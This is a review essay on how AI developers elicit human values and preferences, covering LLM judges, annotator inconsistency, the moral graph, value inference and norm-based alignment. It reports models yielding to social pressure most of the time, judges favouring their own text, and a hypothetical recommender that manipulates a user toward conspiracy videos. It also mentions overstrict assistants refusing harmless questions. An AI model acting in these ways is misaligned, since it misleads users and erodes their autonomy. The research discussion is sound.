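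This was an easier test than the human one, because the models could reread their own earlier replies. When Wu had them state their choices without reasons, four models became much easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to 52%, though six models still rejected nearly all of them. Social pressure worked far better than misinformation. When the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

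As with the human participants, changing a verdict doesn't show that the first one was wrong. A company that collects labels has no reason to argue with its judges, so giving in to pressure is a more serious problem if the judge can see somebody's opinion before it decides. All fifteen models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so current judges may behave differently.

For training, it matters more whether a judge's verdicts match people's. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat, but also notes that judges tend to favour their own writing and that the order of the answers can sway them. Formatting can sway them too. In a small test for *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of texts and preferred the version with markdown formatting, such as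 headings and bullet points, 57% of the time. Four of the five language models preferred it almost every time.

Judges do worse when the right answer depends on the individual. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model with access to people's personal information correctly predicted which answer they strongly preferred only 59.6% of the time, and it chose the personalised answer much more often than they did. A reward model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. People's own inconsistency limits how well any judge can do, but if they repeat 74% of their strong preferences, a judge that always picked their usual favourite would still be right about 85% of the time.

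Consistency is a poor reason to trust a judge, because one that always picked the longer answer would give the same verdict every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two language models with nine people who rated the same 300 answers. The people's ratings correlated at 0.967 on average, so inconsistent human ratings were unlikely to be the main reason the models disagreed with them.

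### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should find out whether annotators' responses express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response, using examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI answers on a scale up to 100. In each example, one person rated the same answer on different occasions.

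| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello," rated 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the response cautiously |
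| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | An answer that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the procedure or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may not be fully settled | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking the same question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing answers to different questions about the same value. None of these checks would catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when others take it to mean "kind," because her answers would be consistent even though she was answering a different question from the others.

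Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where somebody's ratings of an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (the kind of answer Converse suspected in political surveys), 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These numbers don't show how common each kind is among all annotations, because the researchers looked only at ratings that had changed. The classification also depends heavily on their own view of what people could plausibly have preferences about. The person who rated the greeting might have used 50 to mean "nothing special" and 100 to mean "nothing wrong with it." In that case the annotator had a view all along, and the ratings differed because the scale was unclear.

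For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Their data were later used to test the effect of rewording, using three pairs of requests that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

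### Leaving out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that when a company removes highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful changes in 18.6% of cases, and average ratings shift by about 13 points. Both figures need explanation, starting with the meaning of "inconsistent."

This analysis measured how much each person's ratings varied among different requests on the same theme, compared with requests picked at random. It did not check whether people gave the same request the same rating twice. The measure therefore partly separates people who judge by topic from people who judge by detail. Someone who gives 60 to every question about school records counts as more consistent than someone who gives 5 to a question about how schools store grades and 90 to a request for a particular child's address, although the second person may be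 reading more carefully.

The 13 points separate the more consistent half of the annotators from the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that. The 18.6% is harder to reconstruct. In the detailed results, the researchers drew five annotators at a time and compared their majority verdicts with those of the full group. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 18.7%, but no company would apply both filters at once. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline requests, where a small shift can change the verdict, so the effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary dataset.

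The choice of annotators matters, but the results don't show which group is right. The more consistent annotators rated requests as more harmful, so a company that kept only them would train a stricter assistant. That assistant might refuse more of the dangerous requests, or refuse harmless questions because they touch on an alarming subject. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting annotators would improve reward models. Li and colleagues treat disagreement as information about how people see harm. In their data, people who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings. Averaging hides such differences, and excluding annotators may remove a group's view from the data altogether.

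Excluding people whose answers vary also discards information used in the Bradley–Terry formula. If an annotator picks A three times out of four, she weakly prefers A, and the formula gives a gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable. If the company keeps only people who pick A every time, the data will make A look overwhelmingly better, when most people think it is slightly better.

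Ghafouri and colleagues also concede that many comparisons between clearly better and clearly worse answers probably reflect stable preferences. That would help explain why people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, and why the nine people's ratings agreed more closely than random guesses would. The doubts apply mainly to judgements about matters such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support, where people may weigh several considerations differently from one day to the next.

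A company can check for instability by repeating some items, without excluding anybody in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. The company could then give unstable labels less weight or rewrite the questions that produced them. It would still have to decide whether carelessness or a difficult choice caused an unstable answer, because a careful annotator may change her mind about a difficult question more often than a careless one who always picks the first answer.

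### A usable signal or a record of values

Researchers often describe this kind of training as aligning AI with human values, but they seldom say what they mean by values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 widely cited papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The 79% figure is approximate because the reviewers agreed only weakly, after allowing for chance, on whether a paper defined values.

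A missing definition isn't always a fault. Smart and colleagues quote a 2022 paper that helped establish RLHF for language models. In it, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI say that the method aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the researchers and the people they hired, rather than with any broader notion of human values. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise calls preference data a "proxy signal" for goals that developers can't write down precisely.

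On this modest view, an annotator is like a taster in a food factory. Her choices need only help the company make something that customers like. The company can test this by showing new users answers the model gave before and after training. If users prefer the later answers, the labels were useful, even if the annotators couldn't explain their choices and forgot them a minute later. This is often enough for tasks such as explaining photosynthesis clearly or following an instruction to write three paragraphs. The company still has to check that it is testing the right thing, since users might like a confident answer that is wrong.

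A company makes a larger claim when it says its model reflects what people value, or when it uses annotators' harm ratings to decide what everyone else may ask. It then needs to say whose values it means and why those people's judgements should count. It also needs evidence that they understood words such as "harmful" in the same way, and that their answers would stay the same if the questions were reworded. A successful user test can't provide this, because people may enjoy using an assistant that misrepresents what they care about.

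Even a stable comparison doesn't show why the annotator made it. Suppose the father who says he puts family first works as an annotator, and a user has asked whether to accept a promotion with longer hours. One answer lists the career benefits and the other suggests thinking about the children. He picks the answer about the children, and would pick it again next week. He may value family more than work, he may think good advice sounds like this, or he may find the answer better written. In every case, training will raise the reward model's score for that answer. That may be enough to train an assistant that gives advice people appreciate, but to build one that manages his own calendar, developers would need to know which reason was his.

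## Interviews and deliberation as ways to elicit values for AI

The simplest way to find out why the father picked the answer about the children is to ask him. A conversation can also clarify what he means by "family" and when he thinks work should come first. But it gives the interviewer, human or machine, more chances to influence what he says.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect values in enough detail to guide a language model. They ran a trial with 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI paid for it, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. The trial produced a "moral graph", a map of values with arrows pointing from each value to others that people consider wiser.

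Following Charles Taylor, the researchers define a value as a criterion people use in choosing that is not merely instrumental. For someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, a setting that allows intimate conversation counts as a value, but the restaurant being open that evening is merely instrumental.

Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and the weapons that the January 6th rioters used. An interviewing chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 asked what an AI should consider when it replies. People tend to answer with rules or slogans, such as "Abortion is murder." The chatbot then asked what they had paid attention to in a similar choice of their own, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.

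The model used the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, and the participant could edit the card. The cards separate values that share a name. For example, one card about honesty covers admitting how weak the evidence is, another choosing words that the listener won't misread, and a third saying what feels true even when that is hard. The researchers report that 97% of participants arrived at a card.

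GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. By "wiser," the researchers meant that someone who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that situation. The new value might capture what mattered in the old one, or balance it against something else. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

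They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, in which beating a strong value counts for more than beating a weak one. In an invented example about the homework, "enforce the rules" loses to "find out why he avoids it," which loses to "help him find his own reason to study." The last two values have each won one comparison, but with PageRank's usual settings, the three values receive about 18%, 34% and 47% of the total score.

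The researchers chose this method over averaging because they think people's values improve as they learn, and an average would hold back those who have learned most. They therefore treat values as open to criticism, but the criticism comes from other participants and needs no final theory of what is good. Each arrow represents only the claim that one value improves on another in one kind of situation. But an arrow records what most voters consider wise, and most voters in Huckleberry Finn's town would probably have considered him wiser if he had come to put property above his friend.

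### How far to trust the graph

Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes, and 89.1% felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. People who had started with a slogan were no less likely than others to say that their values expressed what they cared about.

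This approval is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because participants in the choice-blindness experiments also accepted and defended answers they had never given. The people in this trial, however, could edit their cards, which gave them a better chance of noticing a mistake. A stronger test would be to interview them again a few weeks later with a different chatbot and compare the two cards.

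The researchers also tested whether the values applied beyond the question that had prompted them. Participants selected cards written for a different question 38.3% of the time and cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. The result could also mean that many cards are vague enough to suit almost any question.

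One result supports the claim that the graph can be used to find expertise without anyone appointing experts. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "informed autonomy," came up in 22% of those conversations. As more people voted, it rose towards the top of the PageRank ordering but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. However, this result concerns only one value in one scenario, and having faced a decision doesn't guarantee good judgement about how to advise others.

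The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change of values looked like a plausible gain in wisdom. A reader who agrees with one story might have agreed just as readily with a good story about the opposite change. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people, and they suggest using real users' accounts instead. Giving one group each story and another group its reverse would show how much of the agreement comes from the storytelling.

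### Inferring values from ordinary conversation

An interviewer who never mentions values has less opportunity to suggest them. For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people in their twenties, mostly friends and contacts of contacts, to chat with an AI companion named Day for about a month. The researchers told Day to act like a curious friend and gave it no instructions about values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about topics such as work, food, games and worries. They also filled in a 57-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire. In a later interview, they judged a language model's interpretation of their chats.

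In one test, the model answered questions in the participant's name, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. Participants saw four unlabelled answers and rated each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). On questions participants had written themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, answers based on their questionnaire scores averaged 4.62, and answers meant to express the opposite of their views averaged 2.27. Participants judged tone and content together, so the chat-based answers may have had an advantage because the model could copy how participants write.

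In another test, the model predicted each participant's answers to the questionnaire. It matched the person's answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time, though random guessing on a six-point scale would come within one point between a third and a half of the time. On questions about freedom of thought, the model came within one point 75% of the time, but a measure that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.01. This is probably because most participants gave similar answers, so a model could come close without any information about the individual.

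When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers. The other five preferred the model's chart, sometimes because their answers had misrepresented them rather than because they had misjudged their own values. One had misread some of the questions, and another said that Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle of the scale.

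Some of the disagreements repeat the father's problem. One woman rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, and the model gave her a 2. She thought the 2 was fair because she cares a lot about nature but does little for it. Other disagreements were plain mistakes by the model. One man gave himself a 5 for valuing wealth, but the model gave him a 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab.

By the end, 13 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. This measures how convincing they found the demonstration rather than its accuracy. Seventeen were worried about companies using the technology to profile people's values.

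### What people say they want from AI

Developers can also ask people directly how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an AI, each a few sentences long. The instructions come from the PRISM dataset, which also contains the inconsistent ratings of identical answers.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by expert sources, some wanted to hear all sides, and some wanted unpopular views without "political correctness." An answer that reports the medical consensus on a vaccine would please the first group but might look like censorship to those who wanted unpopular views. In one conversation the researchers checked, a user dismissed correct answers about COVID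 vaccine safety as propaganda.

People disagreed on other matters. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Many people attached conditions, such as asking the AI never to sound human unless the user requests it, which they couldn't express by clicking on the better of two answers.

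The answers were first thoughts from English-speaking crowdworkers, averaging about 40 words. Nobody asked for forgiveness or meaning in life, but that is little evidence that nobody values them. People may also leave out politeness because they take it for granted. The percentages are also rough, because two people who sorted a sample of the answers into categories agreed only moderately.

In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), twelve researchers kept diaries of occasions when an AI's response didn't fit what they needed. In three-hour workshops, they then worked out which of their values had been at stake, such as research integrity or sustainability. Some of the remedies they proposed involved not using the AI at all, a preference people can't express by choosing between two of its answers. The group was small and came from the organisers' academic contacts,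 so the study shows what such discussions can uncover but not how common those values are.

### Measuring whether users feel understood

Three-hour workshops are too slow for routine use. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 13-item questionnaire that measures how far users feel an AI system fits their values. In the paper's example, an assistant that handles a teacher's email refused a student extra time after a family emergency, because it had information about the teacher's rules but not about the values behind them. The teacher had refused such requests before but would have granted this one.

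The researchers built the scale from 1,429 items in earlier questionnaires, which they narrowed down with the help of seven experts and about 600 members of the public. Answers from about 260 more people supported dividing the scale into two parts. Eight items cover whether the system understands the user, for example whether it knows why she prefers a certain action. The other five cover whether its actions fit what she wants. The overall score is the average of the two parts, so a system that scores 4.5 for understanding and 2 for its actions gets 3.25. The researchers recommend reporting both parts, because a user can feel understood and still reject what the system does.

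They tested the scale on scenes that should produce different scores. People watched a self-driving car make either a careful or a risky turn, or read a chat in which a travel assistant either correctly planned a trip to London, England, or mistakenly planned one to London, Ontario. Scores for the systems' actions differed by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the travel assistant. Scores for understanding differed less, by 0.24 and 0.45.

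The scale can therefore detect when an AI gets something wrong, but it may not show whether values were the problem. For example, an assistant that confuses two cities has made a factual mistake, but it could still share all the traveller's values. Hegemann and colleagues suggest testing whether developers could use the scores to train AI systems. They also warn that a system trained this way might learn to appear to understand people without actually understanding them, and they recommend checking its behaviour separately.

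### Following norms instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, however well they are measured. They think an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms.

Their argument starts from the fact that most preference judgements are made for a particular context. An annotator who judges which answer follows an instruction better is not judging what would be good for the user's life. An assistant that helps someone for years also has to deal with changes in what she wants. If she changes her mind because she has learned something, the assistant can follow her better-informed preferences. But people also drift, take up new ways of life or adapt to oppression, and then neither the old preferences nor the new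 ones are necessarily better informed. In those cases the assistant needs a standard other than the preferences themselves to decide which ones count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the ideal of a good assistant can do this. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, respects the values behind a request and refuses to harm others. An assistant that managed the father's calendar could tell him that a new meeting clashes with dinner and ask what he wants to do, so it would not have to decide whether to go by his words or his timetable.

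They add that developers already train AI partly on norms. Annotators usually judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so their choices are better evidence of what those standards require than of what the annotators want. Norms can also protect people whom a majority would ignore. For example, most users might enjoy an AI that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could have a right to refuse.

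A defender of preferences can reply that norms depend on preferences too. People agree to a norm because they prefer living under it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the copyright holders' veto might be a policy that everyone would prefer on reflection. They also accept that learning from preferences works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Even an assistant with excellent norms would still have to learn its user's preferences, such as whether they like window seats.

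The defender can also ask who has agreed to these norms. The PRISM respondents disagreed about whether an assistant should sound human. If a majority decides, the minority loses out, much as it does when a company averages everyone's ratings. The norms attached to a role can also be bad. For example, employers once thought that a good servant should accept his lower status.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the better argument when a person's preferences conflict or when satisfying them would leave other people worse off. But their proposal still requires asking people what they value. Developers would ask people how an assistant should treat someone who changes her mind, instead of asking which answer they like. The replies would still be statements of what people value, and the wording of the question could still affect them.

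### When AI changes what people want

An assistant that talks to someone every day may change the preferences it is supposed to serve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2024 paper by its co-author Micah Carroll and others on why it is hard to say which of these changes are legitimate.

Suppose a man rates his ordinary news videos 6 out of 10. An AI system could keep showing him these for 100 days, or it could switch to conspiracy videos. He would rate the conspiracy videos 3 for the first ten days, but watching them would gradually change his preferences until he rated them 9 and ordinary news only 2.

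| How we score the 100 days | Ordinary news | Conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| By his ratings at the time | 600 | 840 |
| By his original tastes throughout | 600 | 300 |
| By his later tastes throughout | 200 | 900 |

A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he will be pleased with the result. Judging the options by his original tastes avoids this. But suppose the second option is a course in classical music, which bores him for ten days and then delights him. His ratings could be the same as before, and serving only his original tastes would favour keeping him away from the music.

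So we can't tell manipulation from education by the scores alone. It would help to know whether he understood what was happening and agreed to it. He might sign up for the music course because he hopes to enjoy Bach, but he is unlikely to ask anyone to make him believe in conspiracies. Even informed consent has limits, because he can't know beforehand what having the new tastes will be like.

Few people say they want AI to influence them. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study, 18% of respondents objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence users, and under 1% favoured it.

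Yet an AI can influence people just by describing them. One participant in *AI and My Values* rated the importance of his country's security to him as 5 out of 6. The model gave him a 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. When he read its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have realised that his 5 was a stock answer. But a month of chats about daily life gives people little reason to mention national security, so a fluent explanation may instead have persuaded him that he doesn't care about something he does value.

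Other participants also revised their views after reading the model's explanations, sometimes because they realised they had misunderstood a question. Yun and colleagues recommend that such systems show reasons against their conclusions, their degree of uncertainty, and links to the messages they relied on. To measure how much the explanations influence people's answers, researchers could give some people the model's real explanation and others an equally fluent one for a false score, then ask everyone to answer the questionnaire again.

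### Developers' rules on users' wishes

Developers' published rules give users' stated wishes considerable but not complete authority. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for its models, a model may politely push back when a request goes against the user's overall interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. It must not steer users towards its own agenda.

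In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to consider the goals and unstated standards behind a request, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It also asks whether users would endorse their reliance on the model on reflection. A man who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can give it to him. But if he has said that he wants to become a better programmer, he may not endorse Claude doing all the work for him.

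This test resembles the theories of idealised values, but it covers only one habit instead of everything a person might come to value. The model still has to predict the answer, and it may have little more evidence than the kind of chats from which Yun and colleagues' model wrongly inferred that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. When the model is unsure, it can ask the man whether he wants the code or a lesson.
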